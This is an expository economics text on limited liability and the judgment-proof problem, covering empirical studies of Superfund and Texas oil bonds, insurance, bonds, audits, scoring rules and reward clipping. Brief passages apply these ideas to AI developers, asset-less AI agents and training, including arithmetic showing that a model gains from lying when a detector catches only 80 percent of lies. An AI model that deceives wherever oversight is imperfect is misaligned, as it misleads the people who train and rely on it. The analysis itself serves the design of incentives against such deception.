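A large company can limit how much of its wealth is exposed to lawsuits by having a smaller company do the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. Firms have a strong reason to avoid paying the large damages, and the long delay gives them time to arrange it. Ringleb and Wiggins tested this by statistically analyzing how many small firms entered American industries between 1967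 and 1980. In a book-chapter version, they link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the entry of small corporations in risky sectors.

The pattern fits the theory, but small firms can enter an industry for other reasons. For instance, federal workplace safety regulation also expanded in the early 1970s and may have changed which firms found dangerous work profitable. A count of new firms cannot show whether anyone took less care.

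Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured behavior more directly, by studying companies whose owners suddenly became less exposed to liability. The US Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for sites on the government's priority list. If the polluter is a subsidiary, a company owned by another, the bill may exceed what the subsidiary is worth. Some federal appeals courts had made parent companies pay the rest if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to control it. Others did so only in narrow cases, such as fraud. In 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected these broad tests of control and made it much harder to hold parents liable.

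The ruling changed little in regions that already had the narrow test, so Akey and Appel could use plants there as a comparison. They examined emissions from 1994 to 2003 at plants owned by 6,953 parent companies. Their usual estimate compares each plant with plants of the same parent in the other regions and with plants that emit the same chemical. In the five years after the ruling, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent in the affected regions relative to the others. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17 percent. A March 2018 draft of the paper put the overall increase at 10 percent.

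The ruling seems to have raised emissions by reducing care. Changes to production that prevent pollution, such as modified equipment, became 15 to 17 percent less common, while output and employment did not measurably change. The higher emissions and lower investment in prevention were concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances. Shavell's model predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3 percent. Investors apparently expected parents to benefit, since shares of the more exposed parents gained roughly 1 percent relative to other parents around the Supreme Court hearing, although nothing similar happened when the Court announced its decision.

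Emissions did not rise at plants in the affected regions that had no parent company. Akey and Appel take this as evidence against other regional causes, such as an economic upswing. Emissions in the affected and unaffected regions had also moved in parallel before the ruling, and the result holds when any single court's region is dropped from the data. The plants report their own emissions, but firms face penalties for false reports and not for high figures, and a government audit found that plants' and inspectors' estimates differed by no more than 3 percent in most industries. The ruling might have had a larger effect without a separate law regulating waste at operating sites, which should have limited how much firms could relax their precautions.

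The estimate may be imprecise because the legal test varied only between courts, and eleven regions provide few independent comparisons. An average percentage change is also hard to interpret when nearly 85 percent of the observations show no ground emissions. However, the estimated increase was similar among plants that already polluted the ground in 1997, so the result does not come only from plants that started polluting it.

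### Making small oil producers pay

A 2001 Texas law provides evidence from the opposite direction, because it raised the amount that small oil and gas producers stood to lose. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the law made firms buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, and insurers set premiums according to each firm's finances and safety record. Many producers had very little to lose before the law, and three-fifths earned less than about $251,000 a year from oil and gas. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied what happened when the state extended the requirement, in the form of a bond, to all producers.

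Starting in March 2002, the rule took effect for each firm at its annual license renewal. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to come under the rule. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had a bond with firms that did not yet need one. In an online appendix, Boomhower reports that 28 percent of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7 percent. Output fell by about 5 percent on average among the smallest four-fifths of firms.

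Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of this production. Some expensive production stopped, and Boomhower suggests its cost to society may have exceeded its value. This matches Shavell's argument that people with little to lose take part in risky activities too often.

The environmental results were larger. Before the rule, firms leaving the industry abandoned about 0.08 wells for every lease (a site where a firm has the right to drill) they operated, and afterwards about 0.025. Such orphan wells can leak, and the state has to pay to seal them. Weighted by the number of leases, the abandonment rate fell by 65 percent for all firms and 76 percent for the smallest four-fifths. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig.

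Boomhower considered several other explanations. Texas changed other oil and gas rules in 2001 and 2002, but most of those changes were procedural, such as allowing firms to file permits electronically. License renewals had no measurable effect on small firms' output in the three years before and after the rule's introduction. He also compared Texas with neighboring Louisiana to check for a national shock, such as a change in oil prices. Relative to Louisiana, the yearly rate at which Texas firms left the industry rose by 7.5 percentage points, close to the estimate from Texas alone. Blowouts fell by 51 percent, compared with 66 percent in the matching estimate from Texas alone. Output fell by an estimated 7 percent, also similar to the Texas-only estimate, but the Louisiana comparison was too imprecise to rule out no change in output.

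The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on exits. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so he compared statewide monthly totals before and after June 2001, when the legislature passed the law but had not yet required firms to hold the new bonds. Firms may have prepared early, since insurers look at safety records. Still, the timing links the improvement to the bond less closely than the staggered renewals link the change in output to it. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from firms becoming more careful and how much from careless firms leaving. The Superfund study separates these effects better because production there did not change.

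The Texas rule did not stop firms from abandoning their wells. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* describes how Weatherly Oil and Gas filed for bankruptcy in February 2019 and left behind several hundred wells, many of which had produced nothing for years. Kelli Norfleet, a partner at the law firm Haynes Boone, says in the firm's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026) that there often isn't much money left by the time a bankruptcy gets to environmental costs, and that someone then has to look for the money elsewhere.

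## Legal remedies when fines cannot be raised

Lawmakers can deter people who cannot pay a larger fine by detecting more violations, imprisoning offenders, or raising F_max, the most that a person can lose. They raise F_max by requiring assets or insurance, or by making richer parties share the liability. Employers raise it with bonds and high wages.

### Requiring assets or insurance

A minimum asset requirement bars people from an activity unless they own a certain amount. It raises the lowest F_max among participants by excluding the people with the least to lose, who would also take the least care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, asks when such a requirement is worthwhile if the state can observe people's assets but not their care or their benefit from the activity.

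He proves that a minimum asset requirement is desirable exactly when the average benefit from the activity is smaller than the expected harm from people who take no care. The best requirement is always lower than the harm, because people who own almost enough to pay in full behave almost as they should. Admitting them does society almost no harm, and some of them benefit a great deal from taking part.

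In one of Shavell's examples, put here in dollars, an activity has a 10 percent chance of causing $100,000 of harm, however careful people are, so the average harm is $10,000. Two thirds of people would gain $5,000 from the activity and the rest would gain $15,000, so only the second group should take part. But anyone who owns less than $50,000 expects to pay less than $5,000, and so takes part whatever the gain. The best asset requirement is therefore $50,000, although it also shuts out poorer people who would gain $15,000, more than the average harm they would cause.

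Compulsory liability insurance shuts out fewer people. The usual rule is that a person's coverage and remaining assets must together reach a set amount. If that amount is 100,000 dollars in the example, taking part costs everyone 10,000 dollars on average, which deters those who would gain only 5,000. Anyone with 10,000 dollars can afford the premium, so people who own between 10,000 and 50,000 dollars can now take part. People with less still cannot, because the benefit may be something they can't use to pay the premium, such as the convenience of driving. This is less of a problem for firms, which can often borrow against expected profits.

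Insurance can also increase or reduce the care an injurer takes, depending on what insurers can observe. The injurer in the previous section owns $30,000 and could cause $100,000 of harm. The table compares this injurer's behavior under strict liability without insurance and with a requirement that insurance coverage and assets add up to the full harm.

| Situation | Care | Chance of an accident | Cost the injurer expects | Cost to society |
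|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | $1,099 | 3.3% | $2,099 | $4,432 |
| Insurer observes care | $2,303 | 1% | $3,303 | $3,303 |
| Insurer cannot observe care | $1,006 | 3.7% | $4,663 | $4,663 |

The injurer takes efficient care if the premium reflects the level of care. Otherwise care falls slightly, because paying about 2,700 dollars for the policy leaves the injurer with only about 27,300 dollars, all of which an accident would still take. The insurance requirement still improves the decision whether to take part, because the injurer now bears the whole expected cost.

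A small loss in incentives can eliminate care. In another of Shavell's examples, again put in dollars, care costs 2,490 dollars and cuts the chance of causing 100,000 dollars of harm from 15 to 10 percent. A person with 50,000 dollars takes care because it reduces their expected liability by 2,500 dollars. A premium of more than 200 dollars would reverse that decision by reducing the assets at stake. An asset requirement can therefore be the better rule when insurers cannot observe care, because people who meet it keep all their assets at stake.

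Shavell adds that both kinds of requirement tend to be undesirable when a firm's potential victims are its own customers, who allow for the risk when they decide what to buy. He also notes that the opposite policy, banning insurance, may make risk-averse people more careful for fear of losing what little they have. The law already prevents people from insuring themselves against criminal fines.

### Making someone else liable

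Vicarious liability extends an injurer's liability to another party, such as a parent, a general contractor, a holding company or a lender. F_max then becomes the two parties' combined wealth. Shavell expects this to improve decisions about whether to engage in a risky activity. If the second party can observe how much care the injurer takes, it will also insist on more care.

A lender often cannot, and if it is liable for the 70,000 dollars that the injurer in the table could not pay, it is much like the insurer in the last row. It charges for the risk through higher interest, which leaves the borrower with less to lose. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 1995) shows that lender liability can make accidents more frequent. In Pitchford's model, making lenders liable for part of the harm is more efficient than making them liable for all or none of it. Requiring owners to put in a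 minimum amount of their own capital is equally efficient, although victims may receive less from the lender. In a 2001 reply to comments on the article, Pitchford acknowledged that deep pockets and creditor bargaining power weaken the effect.

Full liability can also deprive firms of credit. Boyer and Laffont (1997), in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, find that full liability works well if the bank has complete information about the firm's activities. If the bank knows less than the firm does, full liability can lead to too little investment, and partial liability works better.

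When a firm's owner (the principal) hires someone (the agent) to prevent accidents but cannot observe the agent's effort, a regulator can fine either of them. An older result, the equivalence principle, implies that the choice makes no difference, because the principal and the agent can undo any division of the fine in their private contract. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, points out that this assumes the principal leaves the agent enough money to pay the fine. The principal has no reason to do so if the agent's insolvency reduces the total the two pay.

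Suppose the fine is $100,000 and the agent owns $20,000. If the regulator fines only the principal, the principal owes the full $100,000. If the regulator splits the fine equally, the principal owes $50,000 but the agent can pay only $20,000, so the total is $70,000. If the regulator fines only the agent, the total is $20,000. Pommey proves that effort never rises as the agent's share of the fine grows, and that it falls over most of the range. A regulator who wants as few accidents as possible should therefore fine only the principal, for the full harm.

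This conclusion has limits, which Pommey describes. The principal may shut down if profits do not cover the expected fine and the cost of precautions, or may also be unable to pay, in which case the agent's money helps. If the agent has most of the bargaining power, fining only the principal can produce more care than is efficient. Nor does the conclusion carry over to two partners who both have to prevent accidents and may both be insolvent, because they can protect their profits by assigning them to whichever partner faces the smaller fine. For partners with the same cost of effort, the first partner's best share of the fine is

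1/2 + (first partner's average wealth − second partner's average wealth) / (2 × harm).

With harm of 100,000 dollars and average wealth of 40,000 and 20,000, the first partner should bear 60 percent.

Companies that expect such liability can distance themselves from the risky business. In 1990, the US Oil Pollution Act effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Van ’t Veld and colleagues recount that Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced they would carry less oil to America in ships they owned or managed. Refiners began to avoid owning oil before it reached their plants, and a Texas trader offered to own it for them during the voyage for at least 10 cents a barrel. The share of ocean-going tankers in US trade owned by single-ship companies rose from 29.6 percent in 1980 to 45.5 percent in 1991. Most of that period came before the Act, so the Act cannot explain the whole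 increase.

### Bonds and wages worth keeping

A person with few assets may still have a deposit or a good job to lose. A worker who posts a bond forfeits it if the employer catches them stealing or shirking. A worker who earns more than other employers would pay loses the difference on dismissal. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, put both into one condition. In the notation used here, honesty pays if

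bond + wage premium ≥ g/q.

The bond and the premium, which the employer controls, take the place of the fine. Together they must add up to at least the deterrence threshold, which is the gain from theft divided by the chance of being caught. If a worker can steal 500 dollars and the employer catches 5 percent of thefts, the threshold is 10,000 dollars.

In this model, bonds cost the employer less than wage premiums, because the employer returns bonds to honest workers but never gets the premiums back. Without bonds, a firm with 1,000 workers would have to pay 10 million dollars in premiums. Raising detection to 25 percent would reduce this to 2 million, so it would be worth spending up to 8 million dollars on the extra supervision. Large bonds would make both the premiums and the extra supervision unnecessary, much as Becker's high fines would replace most policing.

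Employers do not behave this way. Dickens and colleagues report that about 7 percent of private nonfarm workers in the United States were supervisors or inspectors in 1983. Businesses also spent roughly $12 billion a year on security, and estimates of employee theft still ranged from $15 billion to $56 billion a year.

Workers' lack of cash only partly explains why employers rarely require bonds, since employers could still take whatever cash new workers have, and they rarely do. Another obstacle is distrust, because an employer who holds a bond can falsely accuse an honest worker to keep it. Giving forfeited bonds to charity does not solve this, because the employer can still use the threat of forfeiture to make a worker accept lower pay. But Dickens and colleagues doubt that distrust is the main obstacle. If it were, large firms with good reputations should be able to pay less than small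 ones, but they pay more.

American and English courts also refuse to enforce contractual penalties greater than the loss from a breach, but when detection is rare, a bond has to exceed that loss to deter. Dickens and colleagues suspect that morale and ideas of fairness matter most in practice. A demand for a bond suggests distrust, and harsh punishments can antagonize workers who would never have stolen.

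Dismissal avoids the legal obstacle, because courts do not usually treat it as a penalty even if the worker loses more than the damage they caused. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) applies the idea to officials who might take bribes. The government pays them enough that a bribe is not worth the risk of losing the job. Becker and Stigler note that the government can recover the cost by charging an entry fee, but such a fee, like a bond, requires cash that some applicants do not have. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies the theory of high wages to police officers who could forfeit their pensions.

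High wages cannot deter every violation. If a worker has one chance to steal 50,000 dollars and the employer detects 5 percent of thefts, the job would have to be worth a million dollars more than the worker's next-best option to deter the theft.

### The surplus an employer has to leave

Contract theory has a general version of this result. *Limited Liability Contracts* (Sappington, 1983) examines a principal's best strategy when penalties for a risk-neutral agent are capped. The principal can no longer rely on severe punishment for bad outcomes, so they have to offer more for good ones. The agent then earns more than it would take to get them to accept the job, and economists call this surplus a limited liability rent.

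A contract with two outcomes is enough to derive it. The agent can save g by being careless. A careless agent fails with probability q and a careful one with probability f, which is smaller. The principal sees only success or failure and pays s for success and t for failure. The agent expects

s − f(s − t) − g from being careful,

s − q(s − t) from being careless.

Taking care is at least as good as being careless if (q − f)(s − t) ≥ g, so the gap between the two payments must be at least g/(q − f). This is the same threshold that applies to a fine when courts or detectors make mistakes, with s − t replacing the fine.

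Let g be 400 dollars, q 50 percent and f 10 percent. The gap must then be 1,000 dollars. If the agent can lose any amount, the principal can pay 500 dollars for success and charge 500 for failure. A careful agent receives 0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 500 = 400 dollars on average, which just covers the cost of care. An agent who could earn nothing elsewhere will accept these terms, and the principal leaves the agent no surplus.

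If the agent owns nothing, t cannot be less than zero. The principal has to pay 1,000 dollars for success and nothing for failure. A careful agent then receives 900 dollars on average, 500 more than the cost of care. The principal cannot take back this surplus by cutting the payment for success, because the agent would then be careless. For an agent with assets A, the rent is

g(1 − q)/(q − f) − A,

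or zero if this is negative. An agent who can lose 200 dollars therefore keeps a rent of 300, and one who can lose 500 keeps none. Better detection also reduces the rent. If carelessness led to failure 90 percent of the time instead of 50, even an agent with no assets would keep only 50 dollars.

The rent can make the principal give up on care that would benefit the two parties together. In the example, care raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points and costs 400 dollars, so it is worthwhile if success is worth more than 1,000 dollars. But the principal has to pay a penniless agent 900 dollars on average for care and nothing for carelessness, so paying for care is profitable only if success is worth more than 2,250 dollars. If success is worth between 1,000 and 2,250 dollars, the principal accepts carelessness. In Pommey's model, where effort varies continuously, the agent's rent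 rises with effort, so the principal asks for less effort to reduce the rent. Fining the principal for the full harm counteracts this reduction in effort and gives the largest rent to the agent whose carelessness could cause the accident.

With more than two outcomes, the shape of the contract matters as well. *The form of incentive contracts* (2012) shows that when incentives for effort are most valuable in good conditions, the best contract is a debt, under which the agent keeps whatever is left after a fixed repayment. When they are most valuable in bad conditions, a capped bonus is best.

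### AI developers and AI agents without assets

The judgment-proof problem can also arise for an AI developer. Suppose a developer owns 10 billion dollars and one of its systems could cause 200 billion dollars of harm. The developer would pay at most five cents for each dollar of harm, so it has too little reason to guard against the largest accidents, even if it is careful about accidents that cost a few million. Compulsory insurance for the full harm would require insurers who could pay 200 billion dollars. The insurance would improve care only if the insurers could judge how well the developer trains and tests its systems. Extending liability to the developer's lenders raises the problem that Pitchford identified, because lenders may be no better than insurers at judging this.

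An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks such as programming or buying goods with little supervision. If it owns nothing, F_max is zero and no detection rate makes a fine effective. Pommey's result suggests fining the company that deploys the agent, as long as that company can pay. The comparison with a hired worker is loose, because Pommey's worker weighs pay against effort and can be influenced through pay, while a company influences an AI agent mainly through training, instructions and permissions. Money held in the agent's name could compensate victims, but for the same reason it would deter harm only if the prospect of losing it changed what the agent did.

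A court holds a developer liable after someone has suffered harm, whereas an honesty penalty in training applies whether or not the output harmed anyone and takes no property from the model or the developer. The developer's wealth therefore doesn't limit the penalty weight λ. Wealth still matters indirectly, because a developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has more reason to buy a better detector.

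## Truthful reporting when the penalty for a false claim is limited

Employers, grant agencies and tax offices often act on what people tell them but can check only part of it. They want to deter false claims, and because they also decide how much an honest answer earns, they can make up for a weak penalty by reducing the gain from lying.

### What an honest weak claim must earn

Suppose a principal awards a prize, such as a grant, on the strength of applicants' claims. Someone who makes a strong claim wins with probability S, and someone who admits to a weak case wins with probability W. The principal discovers every false claim, but only after the winner has spent some of the money, and can take back just a share c of the prize. A liar with a weak case wins with probability S and keeps the share 1 − c. The truth pays at least as well if

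W ≥ (1 − c) × S.

If the principal checks only a fraction q of the winners, a liar who wins loses the share qc on average, and the condition becomes

W ≥ (1 − qc) × S.

As before, we compare the gain from lying with the expected penalty. In units of the prize, the gain is S − W and the expected penalty is qc × S. The table shows how often honest weak claims must win to deter lying if strong claims win half the time.

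| Share taken back (c) | Every winner checked | Half checked | One in five checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 60% | 20% | 35% | 44% |
| 20% | 40% | 45% | 48% |

A principal can deny honest weak claims any chance of winning without encouraging lies only by checking every winner and taking back the whole prize from those who lied. Otherwise, the principal must let some honest weak claims win or expect people with weak cases to lie. More checking cannot always replace this incentive for honesty. If strong claims win 50 percent of the time and weak ones 10 percent, deterring lies requires an expected penalty of at least 80 percent of the prize for a liar who wins. No checking rate can achieve that when c, the maximum penalty as a share of the prize, is below 0.8.

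The same arithmetic applies to a model in training. If an undetected lie earns a reward of 1, a detected lie earns 0, and the detector catches 80 percent of lies, then lying earns 0.2 on average. An admission of failure must earn at least that much to match lying.

### Awarding a prize before the truth comes out

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, derive the best way to award a single prize under this constraint. Each applicant wants the prize and privately knows how much the principal would gain by choosing them. These values are drawn independently from one distribution. The principal learns the winner's true value afterwards and can then destroy a share c of the winner's benefit. If the principal learns the truth only some of the time, the expected penalty, qc in the notation above, replaces c.

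The principal cannot simply choose the applicant with the highest claim. Applicants with low values have almost no chance if they tell the truth, so they claim the maximum and accept the penalty. Applicants with higher values then have to exaggerate too. Everyone ends up making the same claim, so the principal is choosing at random.

When there are few applicants, the best rule accepts only claims within a certain range and chooses the highest, breaking ties at random. With two applicants, values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and c equal to 0.75, the best range is 0.44 to 0.78. An applicant with a value of 0.1 can claim 0.44 without penalty and wins 22 percent of the time, when the other applicant's value is also below 0.44 and the random draw goes the first applicant's way. Claiming 0.78 would win 89 percent of the time, but the applicant would keep only a quarter of the prize after the penalty,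 so the expected gain is also 22 percent of the prize. The principal gets 0.65 on average, compared with 0.5 from choosing at random and 0.67 if the principal could see the applicants' values.

The lower limit gives weak applicants a chance, and the upper limit stops the strongest from winning so often that others would gain by imitating them. As the number of applicants grows, each weak applicant's chance shrinks, so the principal must also reduce the strong applicants' chances. The range between the two limits narrows until only one threshold remains.

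The best rule is then a shortlist. Applicants say whether they are above the threshold. Those who say yes go on the shortlist, and those who say no are added with a small probability. The principal picks at random from the shortlist, or from all applicants if the shortlist is empty. With three applicants in the example, the threshold is 0.67, and applicants below it reach the shortlist about 7 percent of the time. An applicant above the threshold wins with probability two thirds and one below it with probability one sixth, exactly a quarter as often.

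Beyond this point, extra applicants do not help the principal. With ten applicants, a principal who could see their values would get 0.91 on average, but one who cannot see them still gets 0.67. For evenly spread values, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's formula gives the maximum average for a principal who cannot see them as 1/(1 + √(1 − c)).

| Share taken back (c) | Highest average value | Applicants needed to reach it | Average with that many applicants if values were visible |
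|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 26 | 0.96 |

### When checking costs money

Yunan Li (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, adds a cost k for each inspection and lets the principal decide how often to inspect. If W is the weakest applicant's chance of winning, a claim that wins with probability P requires an inspection rate of

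(1 − W/P)/c

among winners who make it. Claims that win no more often than the weakest need no inspection, and the required rate rises as a claim becomes more attractive.

The best rule generally has two thresholds. If every claim is below the lower one, the principal picks a winner at random and inspects nobody. If the highest claim is between the two, it wins, and the principal inspects it with some probability. If any claims are above the upper threshold, the principal picks one of them at random and always inspects it.

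If an inspection costs 0.135 in the two-applicant example above, with c still at 0.75, the lower threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.6, and applicants below it win 30 percent of the time. No upper limit is needed, because weak applicants now have enough to lose by lying. A claim of 0.8 wins 80 percent of the time, and the principal inspects 83 percent of such winners, which leaves a liar with the equivalent of a 30 percent chance of winning. After inspection costs, the principal gets 0.56 on average. If an inspection cost 0.375 or more, a pure lottery would be best.

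The upper limit becomes necessary again with more applicants, unless the principal can take back the whole prize. Li also finds that a heavier penalty does not always help the principal distinguish among strong applicants. In an example with eight applicants and an inspection cost of 0.4, raising c from 0.8 toward 1 first enlarges and then shrinks the group of top applicants that the rule treats alike. A heavier penalty makes each inspection more effective, so the principal relies less on giving weak applicants a chance. This can require a stricter limit on how often strong applicants win.

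*Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) finds a similar mixture for a principal who has several prizes and limited capacity to check claims. The principal awards some prizes on merit and the rest by lottery among the remaining applicants.

These rules work only if applicants believe that the checks will happen. Because everyone reports honestly under the rules, an inspection never finds a lie, and a principal who wanted to save money would skip it. The principal therefore has to commit to inspecting. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) points out the same need for commitment in group decisions.

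### Tax audits limited by wealth

Taxpayers gain by understating what they have. In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) study an authority that cannot see people's wealth but can pay to audit them. For each level of reported wealth, it sets a payment, the probability of an audit, and a second payment that replaces the first if the person is audited. The authority can never take more than a person owns.

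The best punishment for a lie is to take everything. A person with wealth x who reports a lower level, with payment t and audit probability a, therefore keeps

(1 − a)(x − t)

on average. The truth has to leave at least that much. This resembles the prize constraint with c equal to 1, except that a liar loses all their wealth, including what they owned honestly.

In the paper's example, stated here in dollars, half of the people own $1,000, a quarter own $2,000 and a quarter own $3,000. An audit costs $1,000. The following scheme raises the most money after audit costs.

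| Reported wealth | Payment | Chance of an audit | Payment after an audit confirms the report | Average amount an honest person keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 60% | $1,000 | $0 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | 20% | $0 | $400 |
| $3,000 | $2,200 | 0% | – | $800 |

Someone with 3,000 dollars who reports 2,000 has an 80 percent chance of keeping 1,000, or 800 on average, which is no better than telling the truth. The authority nets 1,100 dollars per person, only slightly more than the 1,000 it would get by charging everyone 1,000 and never auditing.

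The money that richer taxpayers keep is a rent, like the surplus of an agent with no assets to lose. Such a rent goes to whoever would otherwise gain by lying, whether rich taxpayers or prize applicants with weak cases.

People who truthfully report having 2,000 dollars get everything back if an audit confirms it. This refund lets the authority demand a high payment at first, which makes it less attractive for richer people to report 2,000 dollars. But taxpayers must trust the authority to return the money after it has paid for the audit. Border and Sobel show that if the authority would always take everything, it can do no better than a scheme that audits each report either always or never.

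The wealth limit rules out Becker's combination of huge fines and rare audits, but Border and Sobel also have to limit rewards. Without a limit on rewards, the authority in the example could audit only 1 percent of people who report 2,000 dollars and pay 47,500 dollars to each audited person who was honest. Its net revenue would rise to about 1,124 dollars per person. With larger and rarer rewards, revenue would get closer to 1,125 dollars but never reach it.

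### Paying for honest probabilities

When a report is a probability, such as a forecaster's 75 percent chance that a project will succeed, a single outcome cannot prove it false. A scoring rule instead pays the forecaster an amount that depends on both the report and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

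The quadratic rule pays, for example,

100 × [1 − (r − x)²] dollars,

where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. For a forecaster who believes the probability is b, raising r slightly changes the average payment in proportion to b − r, so the best report is r = b. At a belief of 75 percent, the truth earns 81.25 dollars on average, while reporting either 50 percent or certain success earns 75. The payment always stays between 0 and 100 dollars.

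The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, but its scores have no lower bound. The forecaster loses 6.9 points for having given that outcome a probability of one in a thousand, 13.8 points for one in a million, and an infinite number for zero. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting tournament Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule, while Good Judgement Open uses the quadratic one, also known as the Brier score.

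Under the logarithmic rule, a floor on payments can give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster receives 300 dollars plus 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, but never less than zero. A forecaster who is 90 percent sure and says so earns about 290 dollars if right and 70 if wrong, an average of 267.5. Claiming certainty earns 300 or nothing, an average of 270. Anyone who is more than about 87 percent sure does best by claiming certainty, even though an honest report of 90 percent would never have reached the floor. Tests that do not deduct points for wrong answers encourage guessing for the same reason.

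The principal can avoid this by accepting only reports between 5 and 95 percent, so that no payment falls below zero. Anyone whose belief falls within that range then reports it honestly, and anyone more certain reports the nearest limit. As with the restricted claims for a prize, the principal can no longer distinguish the most extreme cases.

### What a fixed range of payments costs

Forecasters also need a reason to do research. If payments had no limits, the principal could make research ten times as rewarding by multiplying a proper scoring rule's payments by ten. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Yingkai Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) asks which rule gives the strongest incentive to do research when every payment must stay within a fixed range.

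For a forecast with two possible outcomes, the best rule bases payment only on the outcome and whether the report is above or below the initial belief. If that belief is 50 percent and payments range from 0 to 100 dollars, the rule pays 100 dollars if the forecaster favors the outcome that happens and nothing otherwise. Research that reveals the outcome raises the average payment from 50 to 100 dollars. Under the quadratic rule, the average rises from 75 to 100 dollars, so the incentive to do research is half as large.

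The gap is wider when research reveals less. If research moves the forecaster's belief to either 40 or 60 percent, it adds 10 dollars to the average payment under the bet but only 1 dollar under the quadratic rule. A forecaster whose research costs 5 dollars would do the research only under the bet. The quadratic rule would have to pay up to 1,000 dollars to match the bet's incentive.

The bet pays the same for a report of 60 percent as for one of 99, so an honest report is optimal, but so is any other report on the same side. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule solves this and barely weakens the incentive. They also find that the quadratic rule is within a constant factor of the best rule available to a principal who does not know the initial belief.

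Spreading a limited reward over many questions can weaken incentives further. When students grade each other's work on several criteria, scoring each grader by the average across criteria may give them little reason to read carefully. Li and colleagues show that letting the grader choose, after reading, which criterion will count can work much better.

Which payments the limit covers also matters. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) limits only the expected payment and finds that the quadratic and logarithmic rules are each optimal in some settings. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) requires payments to be nonnegative but sets no upper limit, and looks for the cheapest rule that makes research worthwhile. If both outcomes are equally likely and it costs 50 dollars to research which one will occur, the bet above pays just enough to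 make the research worthwhile. The principal pays 100 dollars for research that costs 50, and the other 50 dollars are a limited liability rent.

Risk-averse forecasters distort their reports even when payments stay within the range. Under the quadratic rule, someone who believes 75 percent and values money by its square root does best to report about 69 percent, because that brings the payments for the two outcomes closer together. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe how a principal who knows the forecaster's attitude to risk can adjust the payments so that honest reporting is best again. For the square-root forecaster, the principal can pay 100 dollars times the square of the expression in brackets, which keeps payments between 0 and 100 dollars.

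A principal who does not know the forecaster's attitude to risk has fewer options. For the family of preferences that Liu and Saona study, any rule that depends on the report and keeps every forecaster honest must essentially pay one fixed amount if the outcome reported as more likely happens and a smaller fixed amount if it does not. Such rules reward the forecaster for naming the more likely outcome but not for giving its exact probability. To elicit exact probabilities, the principal can pay with chances to win a fixed prize.

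## Clipped rewards and rewards that cannot fall below zero

A principal who must keep payments within a fixed range loses some power to punish false reports. Developers who train AI systems often choose to keep rewards within such a range because very large rewards and penalties can disrupt learning. The limits of the range, and the point in the calculation at which the program applies them, determine how much of a penalty for false reports remains.

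### Why designers bound rewards

DeepMind's program DQN learned to play many Atari games with a single set of hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm that its designers choose in advance. The games award points on very different scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. DQN clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so the ghost also counted as 1 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*).

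Larger rewards cause larger changes to the network's weights, so a learning rate that suits Pong could make training on Ms. Pac-Man unstable. Van Hasselt and colleagues calculate that, with a standard training method, doubling the values a network must predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) tested a simple learning program on a chain of nine positions and multiplied all its rewards by a constant. Performance dropped quickly when the constant was much larger or smaller than 1.

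Clipping solves this problem by changing the goal. If all rewards in a game are larger than 1, the program learns to collect rewards as often as possible, whatever their size. Two items worth 10 points each then count for more than one ghost worth 1,600. Clipping works well in most Atari games, but van Hasselt and colleagues warn that it does not carry over to other tasks and sometimes produces qualitatively different behavior. It also treats a mistake that loses 1,000 points the same as one that loses 1, so a designer can't use a larger penalty to mark the more serious mistake.

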